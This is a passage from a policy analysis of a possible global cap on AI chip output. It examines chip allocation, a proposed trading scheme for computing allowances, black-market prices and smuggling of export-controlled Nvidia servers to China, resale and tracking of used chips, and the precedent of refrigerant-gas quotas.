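If a law only limited output, suppliers would probably allocate chips much as they did in the 2026 shortage, relying more on contracts and their own choice of customers than on price. CNAS reports that customers have booked TSMC's capacity for its newest generation of processors through 2028, and that they had booked all the capacity of a planned Arizona plant before construction began. Google reportedly could not meet its 2026 target for AI chip production because it had not reserved enough capacity in time. AI companies in turn rationed access to their services. Anthropic, for example, tightened usage limits at peak hours.

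Buyers can also get a place by prepaying. Nvidia's annual reports list advance payments to suppliers for reserved capacity. A buyer that pays a year before delivery in effect gives the supplier a year's interest on top of the list price. Prepayments and long commitments thus act as a partial auction that favors companies with cash and good credit.

These methods help suppliers because a contract shows that an order is genuine, which matters to manufacturers that received duplicate orders during the pandemic. But when circumstances change, reservations can keep chips from the buyers who value them most. Carmakers canceled chip orders early in the pandemic and lost their places to other industries. When car sales recovered, vehicles worth tens of thousands of dollars sat unfinished because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars each. CNAS cites an estimate that this cost the car industry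 $210 billion in 2021. With that much at stake, carmakers could have outbid almost anyone, but manufacturers had already committed the capacity.

Under a lasting cap, buyers without a reservation could no longer turn to new plants for chips. A new AI company might be willing to pay more than an established one and still get nothing until an existing contract expired, whereas an auction would at least let it bid. University researchers would fare badly under either system. For fiscal 2026, Congress approved $30 million for the National AI Research Resource, which gives them access to computing, while the five largest American cloud and technology companies planned to invest nearly $700 billion.

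### A proposal to trade computing use

Few people have worked out a detailed trading scheme for AI. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes one to cut emissions and help small companies and academics. Each large AI company would receive free annual allowances for the electricity it uses to run models for customers. It could sell unused allowances or save them for later years, and would pay heavy penalties for using more electricity than its allowances cover. The scheme limits the use of computing rather than the output of chips. It also exempts training, so a developer could buy as many chips as it liked to build more powerful models.

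A company's allowance would be its amount of computing, times a benchmark for electricity per operation, times an adjustment factor. Companies more efficient than the benchmark would have allowances left to sell. Bornstein and Bedi give a proof that the scheme reduces computing. In their model, a company chooses an amount of computing *x*, which costs *a* per unit, and loses 1/x^k from the imperfect performance of its models, where *k* measures how quickly more computing helps. Without the scheme the best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). With an allowance price of *b* per unit, it is:

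x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

If *k* is 1, *a* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.03, computing falls from 10 units to 5.

The proof treats the company's free allowance as a fixed number, but under the proposed formula it grows with the company's own computing. If each extra unit of computing earns a free allowance for a share *s* of itself, the effective allowance price is *b* × (1 − *s*). The company in this example chooses 8.8 units when *s* is 0.9 and 10 when *s* is 1, the same amount it would choose without the scheme. A delay between using more computing and receiving more allowances would weaken this effect but not remove it. The model also assumes the allowance price instead of deriving it from supply and demand. If free allowances covered everyone's needs, that price would be close to zero.

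Allowances grow with use, so the scheme has no fixed total and isn't really a cap. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, and total computing to fall with it, but a lower benchmark only means less electricity per operation, and companies could still run many more operations. The formula is a plausible way to reward efficiency, but a chip cap could use something like it only if the regulator scaled down every company's allocation to fit a fixed total.

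## What black-market prices for export-controlled chips show

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that writes the rules and tightened them in October 2023, says they are meant to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips critical for military advantage. By 2026 the ban covered Nvidia's most powerful Blackwell chips, including the B300. The US government approved sales of the older H200 for a share of the revenue, but Chinese customs officers had orders to block those chips at the border, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. The Insider's *WP*, a Russian summary of a Washington Post report, notes that Chinese law does not forbid the sale of the banned chips. The "black market" in Shenzhen therefore operates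 fairly openly, and the people who divert chips from other countries bear most of the legal risk.

The black-market premium is a chip's price where its sale is banned divided by its price where its sale is legal. For export-controlled chips, this is the price in China divided by the price in the United States.

### Prices of a B300 server

The best price record is for a server containing eight B300s. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) reported the first two prices in the table for Reuters, citing four industry sources. The next two come from the Financial Times, as reported in OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market* and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Washington Post reporters got the November prices by asking traders in Shenzhen's electronics market. The South China Morning Post got the December price from three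 resellers, according to Freedom Bunker (2026), a repost from the financial blog ZeroHedge.

| Date | Price in China | Original report | US price in the same report | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | Reuters | $500,000 | 1.2 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1.0 million) | Reuters | $550,000 | 1.9 |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | Financial Times | $400,000 | 2.8 |
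| October 2026 | $2.8 million | Financial Times | $600,000 | 4.7 |
| Late November 2026 | $3.0–3.4 million | Washington Post | $500,000–600,000 | 5.0–6.8 |
| Early December 2026 | 22 million yuan ($3.0 million) | South China Morning Post | $770,000–1.2 million | 2.5–3.9 |

Many of these figures are sellers' quotes for hardware that nobody independently verified. One of the December resellers said that B300 servers had long been out of stock, so buyers may not actually be paying the quoted price. Still, the reports agree reasonably well. A trader told the Washington Post that the server had cost $2 million two months earlier, and the South China Morning Post's resellers recalled a price of about 15 million yuan, or $2.2 million, a few months before December.

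The premium appears to fall by almost half between November and December only because the sources used different US prices. The Chinese price did not fall. The Washington Post used an estimate by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, and the South China Morning Post used listings that vary with the hardware partner. For a $3 million server, a US price of $500,000 gives a premium of 6, and $1.2 million gives 2.5. Part of the difference between the US prices could be real, since rising memory costs made servers more expensive everywhere in 2026. Even with the highest US price, the premium more than doubled within a year, so it is much more certain that the premium rose than how large it is.

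The premium had not risen steadily before that. In June 2023, vendors in Shenzhen asked $20,000 for an A100, double the usual price, according to The Japan Times' *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips* (2023). By July 2025, a server with eight B200s cost only about 50 percent more in China than in the United States, and the B300 server's premium started at about 20 percent.

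### What the premium consists of

A smuggler has to buy the server abroad, pay for transport and middlemen, and accept some risk of losing the goods or going to prison. Let *C* be the price abroad, *t* the cost of transport and middlemen, *F* the expected punishment (its probability times its cost to the smuggler in money), and *s* the chance that officials seize the server. The lowest price at which smuggling breaks even is:

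S = (C + t + F) / (1 − s)

If the Chinese price is higher than *S*, the rest is scarcity profit.

Transport can be very cheap. Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market* cites a Wall Street Journal report about a student who took six Nvidia chips past customs in Singapore for a fee of $600, or $100 a chip, although a single chip sold for tens of thousands of dollars. Whole servers are harder to hide, but the early gaps between Chinese and US prices limit how much smuggling them can have cost, because the gap had to cover transport, middlemen and risk and still leave a profit. Financial Times figures in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* (2025) put the gap for a B200 server at about $150,000 in July 2025. For a B300 server late that year, it was roughly $85,000. By December 2026 the gap was between $1.8 million and $2.5 million.

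Freight and ordinary commissions can't account for a twentyfold increase, but punishment might account for some of it. Suppose the server costs $600,000 abroad, transport and middlemen cost $100,000, and officials seize one server in five. The smuggler also runs a 2 percent risk of a sentence he would pay $10 million to avoid, which adds $200,000. The break-even price is then about $1.1 million, leaving $1.9 million of scarcity profit on a $3 million sale. To eliminate that profit, officials would have to seize seven servers in ten or raise the risk of the sentence to 17 percent. All these numbers except the two server prices are invented, but they suggest that scarcity profit makes up most of the recent premium, unless enforcement has become far more effective than the continued offers imply.

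Profits that large should attract more smugglers, whose competition would bring the price down. The profits can last if few people have both a source of servers abroad and buyers who trust them. Nvidia made such sources rarer in 2026 by cutting its list of authorized Asian buyers by more than half. A distributor willing to divert a server who knows its price in China can also demand a share of the profit, so the final seller may keep much less than $1.9 million.

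Fraud and missing warranties have the opposite effect on the price, because they make a smuggled server less valuable to its buyer. According to The Insider, dealers in Shenzhen show the goods only after the customer has paid. If one customer in ten then received nothing, a quote of $3 million would amount to $3.3 million per server delivered. Nvidia offers no service or support for diverted systems, so buyers must arrange their own repairs. Pan and colleagues found that many Chinese technology companies avoid having Nvidia hardware on their books because they fear US sanctions. A server without these drawbacks would sell for even more in China. Sellers who promise spare parts or replacements take on some of the risk and presumably charge for it.

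A bank loan gives a rough check on the quotes, since a lender has money at stake. Freedom Bunker reports that Bloomberg traced a rack of 72 Blackwell chips to a data center in Shanghai, where a local company had pledged it as collateral for a $14 million loan. The loan comes to about $194,000 per chip, or $1.6 million for eight. Banks usually lend less than collateral is worth, so the loan supports a Chinese price well above the American one, though it does not confirm a price of $3 million.

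### Why rents rose less than purchase prices

In April 2026, renting a B300 server in China cost up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. That is about $4.80 per chip-hour if the server runs all the time, close to the $4.55 charged outside China the previous November. In June the Financial Times found that rents in China matched or exceeded American ones. The rental premium was therefore modest in the spring, when the purchase premium was already about 2.

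If the purchase price of a chip reflects the rent it will earn, equal rents should mean roughly equal prices. Buyers may have paid a premium in China because they expected rents there to rise, or because they wanted their own machines, which no provider could cut off. Some providers could afford to charge low rents because they had bought their servers before the price rose. It is also possible that few buyers paid the quoted prices. At April's figures, 37 months of rent would have covered the price of a server. At a price of 22 million yuan, the same payback period would require rent of about 600,000 yuan a month, or $15 per chip-hour. If Chinese rents were still far below that in December, the purchase premium greatly overstated the shortage of computing power at the time.

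### Better enforcement or stronger demand

The premium can rise because a crackdown reduces supply or because demand booms, so an increase doesn't prove that enforcement works. Pan and colleagues' sources named both causes. They said prices rose sharply after US authorities prosecuted a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in March. Use of three Chinese AI developers' models, measured in tokens, had also grown as much as six- or sevenfold since December.

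Between late 2025 and December 2026 the price in yuan rose by a factor of 5.5. If the price elasticity of demand was 1 and demand stayed the same, the number of servers on offer would have had to fall by 82 percent to produce that increase. If supply stayed the same instead, demand would have had to grow by a factor of 5.5. Either is possible, but probably supply fell and demand grew.

The most useful further evidence would be a count of the servers reaching China, which would fall after a successful crackdown and rise in a boom. Smuggling fees would also help. If couriers and forwarding companies charged much more, enforcement had probably raised their risks, whereas a boom would mainly raise dealers' profits. Prices of older chips are less helpful, because Chinese buyers would turn to A100s both when smugglers could not deliver B300s and when they needed more computing power. The price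 of a server with A100s rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 in June. The cause was specific to China, since A100 rents on the world market rose by only 9 percent between January and October, but it could have been either of these.

Comparing prices with rents can reveal a third cause, stockpiling. In September, SMM, which publishes daily Chinese price quotes, reported that the price of one gaming card had risen 12 percent in about two weeks while rents for servers built with it stayed the same. SMM said buyers were still hoarding the hardware.

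A low premium is just as ambiguous. In 2024, small Chinese companies charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight banned A100s, versus $10 in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China*. Smuggled chips were evidently plentiful relative to demand. An official who judged enforcement by the premium alone would have concluded that it failed in 2024 and succeeded in 2026, and could have been wrong about how much enforcement contributed to the change.

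### The rule of November 2026 as a test

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not import. BIS had once advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule of November 16 closed this route for large users. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center worldwide that gives companies headquartered in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a license.

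The rule took computing power away from Chinese users without reducing the world's output of chips. In theory, prices should then rise inside China and fall elsewhere, and the reports fit this prediction. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* reports that sellers began offering thousands of B300s that data centers had bought to serve Chinese customers, and that one seller explicitly blamed the rule. According to an index from the start-up Liquid Compute, B300 rents outside China fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) reports that customers inside China who could not buy servers turned to renting, and that B300 rents there rose nearly 10 percent after mid-November. Together these changes would make renting in China about 18 percent more expensive relative to renting elsewhere.

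The timing is less convincing. Liquid Compute's chief executive says in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* that rents outside China had already begun to fall in October. The server price in China had reached $2.8 million that month, so most of its rise also came before the rule. Freedom Bunker contrasts a rise of almost 50 percent in China with falls of 7 to 40 percent elsewhere, but the rise took several months and the falls took only weeks.

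Some of the earlier price movement may have come from buyers anticipating the rule. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls the rule "long-awaited", and a company that expected to lose its overseas computing had reason to buy servers beforehand. Nvidia had also reportedly told its cloud partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies, which would have had a similar effect to the rule. About ten days after the rule, Nvidia told server makers to stop shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. The price changes therefore reflect several restrictions, and we can't say how much the rule itself contributed.

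The surplus outside China was also limited. Goldman Sachs estimated that Chinese customers accounted for 0.5 to 0.75 gigawatts of data center demand in Southeast Asia. That was 15 to 25 percent of the region's total, but at most half of what CoreWeave alone had running in August. Even after the fall, the Liquid Compute index was 58 percent higher than a year earlier. Rents after mid-February 2027, when the 90 days run out, would be a better test.

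### What carries over to a global cap

An export-control premium is the difference between a chip's price in a restricted market and its price in an unrestricted one. A global cap would raise the legal price everywhere, so there would be no uncapped market to compare with.

As a result, the black-market premium could fall while chips became scarcer. In the earlier example, a chip costs $30,000 to supply and a cap raises its price to $50,000. Suppose that getting a chip to a forbidden buyer adds $15,000. Under export controls without a cap, that buyer pays $45,000, or 1.5 times the legal price. Under the cap, the buyer pays $65,000, or 1.3 times the legal price. If governments tightened the cap until the legal price was $70,000, the ratio would drop to about 1.2. To measure the scarcity caused by the cap, a regulator would have to compare the legal price with an estimate of what the price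 would be without the cap.

A premium of 5 in China also doesn't mean that a cap would multiply prices by 5. With an elasticity of 1, the cap would have to hold output to a fifth of what buyers wanted. Chinese buyers have no legal supply of B300s, and the quotes reflect the few who still want one at almost any price. If the quotes are genuine, some buyers will pay about $375,000 for a chip that costs $60,000 to $150,000 in the United States. But the price under a moderate cap would depend on buyers willing to pay much less.

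A cap would also affect other buyers differently than export controls do. When Chinese customers lost access to computing power in Southeast Asia, the owners offered it to Americans. Under a cap, factories would never make the chips beyond the limit, so no other region would get a surplus.

Export-control premiums would be a closer guide if a major chip-producing country refused to join the cap, because buyers elsewhere could then smuggle chips from an uncapped market. They would also be useful if each country had its own limit on chip purchases and could not trade it. Chips would be cheaper in countries with generous limits, and smugglers would profit from the price difference. Letting countries trade their limits would remove most of that difference, but buyers barred from buying chips at all would still pay a premium.

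## Smuggling and resale of used chips under a global cap

Smugglers who supply China first buy chips legally in another country, at an ordinary price. If every country limited chip output, contraband could come from four sources: undeclared existing chips, chips that authorized users pass on, stolen chips, and chips that plants make but don't report. Only unreported production adds to the world's computing power. The other three leave chips out of inspectors' sight, which matters mainly if an agreement also restricts who may use chips or for what, as MIRI's draft does by banning large training runs.

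### What each source would earn

In the earlier example, a chip costs $30,000 to supply, a cap raises its legal price to $50,000, and a forbidden buyer pays $65,000. If governments tighten the cap until the legal price is $70,000, the forbidden buyer pays $85,000. The table shows what the seller gains in each case, before subtracting payments for transport and middlemen or accounting for the risk of punishment.

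| Seller | Gain at a legal price of $50,000 | Gain at a legal price of $70,000 |
|---|---|---|
| User who paid the legal price | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| User who got the chip at cost and may not resell it | $35,000 | $55,000 |
| Plant with unreported output | $35,000 | $55,000 |
| Thief | $65,000 | $85,000 |

A tighter cap therefore makes theft, secret production and the resale of subsidized chips more profitable, but not diversion by users who paid full price, because their gain depends on the premium that forbidden buyers pay. Allowing legal resale would also give users with subsidized chips less reason to sell illegally, since they could earn $20,000 from a legal sale and only $15,000 more from an illegal one.

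A higher price draws more undeclared chips onto the market, but it can't create more of them once the cap has started, and the existing ones wear out within several years. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a rough idea of how many there could be. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide (apparently counted in H100-equivalents), Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to specific companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million. Many of those probably belong to small companies that would declare them if the law required it. But known owners could declare fewer chips than they have.

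### How many chips smugglers have moved to China

The only estimates of large-scale chip smuggling concern the evasion of export controls. CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly a few thousand, into China in 2023. For 2024, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

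That figure comes from a model of two routes: small lots bought from resellers and large orders placed with server builders or chipmakers. The researchers set plausible ranges for inputs such as the number of buyers and the size of their orders, using news reports where they could, and ran the model many times with random values from those ranges. The result extrapolates from known cases. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, although CNAS considers these claims unreliable.

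Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's. The median estimates for the number of physical chips smuggled are 169,000 for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025.

Epoch AI averaged two estimates. The first starts from public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this number to allow for false allegations, then scaled it up by assuming that journalists and authorities detect about a quarter of all diversion, a rate based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The median result is 530,000. The second estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells, and its median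 is 700,000.

Two cases account for about nine tenths of the alleged total in the first estimate: the Supermicro prosecution and the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centers reportedly hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. Averaging the two estimates produced a narrower range than either had alone, which makes sense only if their errors are largely unrelated. But both estimates draw on some of the same news reports, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

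China's customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. However, customs records often disagree for innocent reasons. For example, one agency may record where goods were made and the other where they went next. Investigators have documented very little smuggling shipment by shipment. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that studies illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments from three countries, worth about $13.4 million in total.

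### Cases in court

US prosecutions give firmer evidence about individual schemes, although few of the defendants have gone to trial. A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s in about seven months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports the prosecutor's statement that authorities kept roughly $100 million worth from leaving the country.

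The Supermicro case is much larger. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder, a sales manager and a contractor with conspiring to divert servers worth about $2.5 billion, though Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. The company itself is not a defendant. The contractor pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, and is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the co-founder pleaded not guilty and has a trial date of November 2, and that the sales manager is a fugitive.

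In a third case, federal agents arrested the owner of a California company in October 2026 on charges of smuggling more than $300 million in hardware, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). The charges are still unproven.

Convicted smugglers may serve far less than the maximum sentence. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports a sentence of one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips. The maximum for violating the main export control statute is 20 years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Suppose a smuggler would pay $1 million to avoid a year in prison and has a 2 percent chance of serving one. The expected punishment then adds only $20,000 to the break-even price of a server that sells for $3 million. One case is weak evidence of typical sentences,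 but enforcement is also poorly funded. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made $140 million in three reported cases, while BIS had $55 million a year to enforce export controls.

### The market in used accelerators

Most resale of AI chips can happen without smuggling. Cloud companies sell hardware they are replacing, creditors sell the assets of failed start-ups, and brokers find buyers for both. These chips are often good enough for demanding work. According to the think tank IFP, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used the older Hopper chips at the end of 2025. IFP also found that developers keep using older generations to train leading models for about four years.

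Reporters for Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) met many participants in the Chinese trade, including middlemen, small trading companies, and independent repair shops that salvage parts from dead circuit boards. Some shops rebuild GPUs with more memory than Nvidia's versions have. The shops do ordinary repair work and only sometimes handle export-controlled chips.

Owners can lease chips instead of selling them. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) covers a CBS News investigation of US-based companies with Chinese owners, some of which had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia. A lease changes who uses a chip but not who owns it, and the chip can stay where it is if the customer works remotely.

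Buyers of used chips risk fraud because they can't easily tell how worn a chip is or whether the seller owns it. Suppose half the used H100s on offer are worth $20,000 each to a buyer and the other half, which are worn, are worth $8,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $14,000. If the owners of good chips want at least $16,000, they won't sell, and only the worn chips will remain on the market. Tests, warranties and reputable dealers reduce this problem. A cap would add the risk that the authorities would confiscate a stolen or undeclared chip from a buyer who acted in good faith.

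A cap would probably enlarge the used market, because more buyers would turn to old chips and those chips would stay in service longer. Much of this trade would be useful. If a chip is worth $20,000 to the university that owns it and $45,000 to a drug company, a sale at any price in between benefits both, for a total gain of $25,000. Without a cap, the drug company could have ordered a new chip. A ban on resale would leave many chips with users who value them less, as happens with plates in Beijing's license-plate lottery.

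Resale would make chips harder to track. Suppose each of 20 million chips changes hands three times, and 1 percent of sales go unrecorded. Almost 600,000 chips would then have gaps in their records. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about that many H100-equivalents into China. Most of the gaps could be honest mistakes, but inspectors would have trouble telling them from diversions. Repairs complicate the records further, because a rebuilt accelerator may contain a processor from one board and memory from another.

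### Registers, location checks and other responses

**Registration of ownership.** Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Seven include a register of chip locations, but only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips. CNAS has suggested a narrower rule requiring companies to notify BIS when export-controlled chips are exported or change owners. A register would be fairly cheap. If 2 million chips changed hands each year and each notice cost $50, the total would be $100 million, compared with a yearly scarcity rent of $120 billion in the earlier example. A register could also help honest resale, because buyers could check that the seller owned the chip. But it would miss undeclared chips and would not show who was leasing a chip.

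*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a report from the think tank CSIS, recommends certified distributors, preapproved carriers and digital shipping documents. These would make the first sale of a chip more secure. If governments extended them to used chips, small dealers might find certification too expensive, and a university with an old cluster to sell would have fewer buyers.

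**Location checks.** The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and to notify the government if they suspected diversion. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to attach it to the annual defense bill, which had not yet passed. The draft allows tracking by inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

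The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says that location verification is proven and needs no hardware changes. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could do it. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia has since announced it will require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking technology. This makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend, at least where the chip's owner cooperates.

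Location checks suit export controls better than a global cap. To enforce export controls, regulators often need to know only that a chip isn't in China, but under a cap, a forbidden customer could remotely use a chip in a permitted country, or even in its declared data center. Inspectors would also have to find out whether a chip that stopped responding had broken, gone into storage or changed hands. Honest sellers would face little burden if they could update a chip's registered location quickly.

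Nvidia's refusal to support or repair diverted chips costs it little and makes contraband less valuable, though independent repair shops make up for some of the lost support. If Nvidia refused to support any chip resold outside its own channels, some honest buyers' chips would also fail early, and these would be hard to replace under a cap. Nvidia might not mind, because fewer working old chips would mean higher prices for new ones. Regulators could prevent this by requiring makers to support any registered chip, whoever sold it.

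A government could run a voluntary buy-back, offering the market price for any undeclared chip and promising not to punish its owner. Suppose the government offers $50,000 and a forbidden buyer would pay $65,000. If middlemen take $10,000 and the owner counts the risk of punishment as a $10,000 loss, the illegal sale is worth only $45,000 to the owner, who accepts the government's offer. If the forbidden buyer raises the price by more than $5,000, the owner sells illegally.

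Buying a million chips at that price would cost $50 billion, but the government could recover most of the money by registering the chips and reselling them, which would also leave the supply for honest buyers intact. The lasting costs would be testing, administration and overpayment for worn chips. A harder problem is that if the government bought chips without checking where they came from, it would also pay thieves and secret manufacturers the full market price. Officials would therefore have to exclude stolen chips and those made after the cap began. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison has no policy category for buy-backs.

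### Whether small diversions matter

One argument from trade economics is that enforcement can't keep up when the price gap is large, because a wider gap leads more people to look for new smuggling routes and makes stopping them more expensive. Dealers in China kept offering B300 servers after the 2026 prosecutions, which gives the argument some support. But high prices in China may partly reflect successful enforcement, and they don't show how many chips get through.

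A common reply is that small leaks matter little, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in one place. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that this training requires huge, visible and expensive infrastructure, so governments can concentrate on five to ten companies. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, unless someone is deliberately hiding them. They can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The allegations against Supermicro's associates also suggest that diversion isn't always small.

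How many chips a forbidden training run would need depends on where the agreement sets its limit. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training, and developers might achieve 40 percent of that in practice. A run of *C* operations lasting *t* seconds then needs:

N = C / (4 × 10^14 × t)

By this calculation, a 100-day run would need about 290 chips to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations, 2,900 to reach the 10^25 limit proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 290,000 to reach the 10^27 limit in two other proposals. The reply is therefore strong for the highest limit and weak for MIRI's. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips that reached China in the Houston case, about six times as many as a run at MIRI's limit would need. Better training methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, so governments might have to lower any limit over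 time, and fewer diverted chips would then be enough to break it.

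## Refrigerant gases, a production cap that brought high prices and smuggling

Governments have limited the supply of refrigerant gases since 1989, first to protect the ozone layer and later to slow global warming. The limits raised prices and led to windfalls, hoarding and smuggling. Governments also taxed some of the gains and paid poorer countries to comply, so the case contains nearly every problem that a cap on AI chips would raise. The gases belong to two families, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy ozone, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of them. HFCs don't destroy ozone, but many trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

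### CFC quotas and the American windfall tax

The Montreal Protocol, a treaty signed in 1987, froze industrial countries' CFC production at its 1986 level from July 1989 and scheduled a 50 percent cut over the following decade. Governments later turned the cut into a ban. The treaty weighted each gas by its power to destroy ozone, so a company could make more of a milder gas if it made less of a harmful one.

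The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave producers and importers free quotas in proportion to their 1986 volumes. In *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, Hembra (1989) told Congress, on behalf of its audit office, that EPA considered free quotas simple to run, economically efficient and clearly lawful. EPA also conceded that they could bring "substantial windfalls to a small number of CFC and halon producers" (halons are related gases used in fire extinguishers). The same companies were developing the substitutes, and a windfall on the old gases would give them a reason to delay the new ones.

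EPA was still considering an auction or a fee. Hembra warned that courts might treat either as a tax, which only Congress can levy. If EPA replaced the quotas with an auction and a court then struck it down, the United States might fail to comply with the treaty. Hembra therefore suggested that Congress settle the matter. Later in 1989, Congress passed a tax on ozone-depleting chemicals.

The tax began at $1.37 a pound in 1990, about twice the price of the gas, according to ILSR, an American research group. The later figures come from Boroshok's *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995*, a study for the US tax authority. The revenue includes taxes on stocks of the chemicals and on imported products made with them.

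| Year | Base rate per pound | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | $3.35 | $757 million |
| 1994 | $4.35 | $612 million |
| 1995 | $5.35 | $515 million |

The tax rate for each chemical was the base rate times its ozone-depletion factor. Tax revenue fell because companies sold or used 375 million pounds of the taxed chemicals in 1993 but only 135 million in 1995.

Boroshok argues that the production limits would have raised prices anyway, so the tax captured money that would otherwise have gone to producers. This holds as long as the quota is what limits output. If the tax is larger than the scarcity rent, it raises the price further and output falls below the quota. Hoerner credits the tax with reducing production well beyond what the treaty required, which would mean it did more than capture windfalls. But US law had by then become stricter than the treaty, and Boroshok credits the rapid decline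 to that law and the industry's new substitutes.

Congress also taxed existing stocks, so whenever the rate rose in January, companies paid the increase on gas they already held. They kept stockpiling, and by January 1994 taxed inventories were 35 percent larger than a year earlier. Production ended in January 1996. Roughly 90 million American cars were then on the road, and garages had converted only about 5,000 air conditioners from CFC-12, the main car refrigerant. By then, American companies had stockpiled an estimated 90 to 150 million pounds of CFCs, which retailed at $28 to $40 a pound.

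The gas had cost about $0.70 a pound before the tax, and the 1996 tax added $5.80, so together they made up only about $6.50 of that price. More than $20 a pound went to storage, ordinary retail markups and the profits of whoever held the gas. Larger companies had reserved 90 percent of the stockpile under long-term contracts, and small companies competed for the rest.

### The illegal trade in CFCs

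Developing countries had about ten more years before their own limits began, so they remained a legal source of cheap gas. According to the Minnesota Daily, CFCs sold for less than $2 a pound in India or Mexico and for $13 to $20 on the American black market. US officials estimated that smugglers had brought in 20 million pounds, or about 9,000 tonnes, in a single year. Officials had seized 1.5 million pounds up to then, which would be only about 7 percent of the smuggled gas even if they had seized it all in that one year. By the break-even formula used earlier for servers, a 7 percent chance of seizure adds 15 cents to the cost of a pound of gas bought for $2.

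Estimates of worldwide smuggling in the mid-1990s range from 20,000 tonnes a year, in *Unfinished Business* by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, to 38,000 tons, in *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs* by EFCTC, the European refrigerant makers' association. Saoshiro's *Black market CFCs move South* equates 20,000 tons with about 20 percent of global production. In the United States, smuggled gas may have met as much as 30 percent of demand for CFC-12 in 1996, according to Down To Earth's *The ozone piracy*. Such shares can rise without any increase in smuggling, because legal supply is shrinking.

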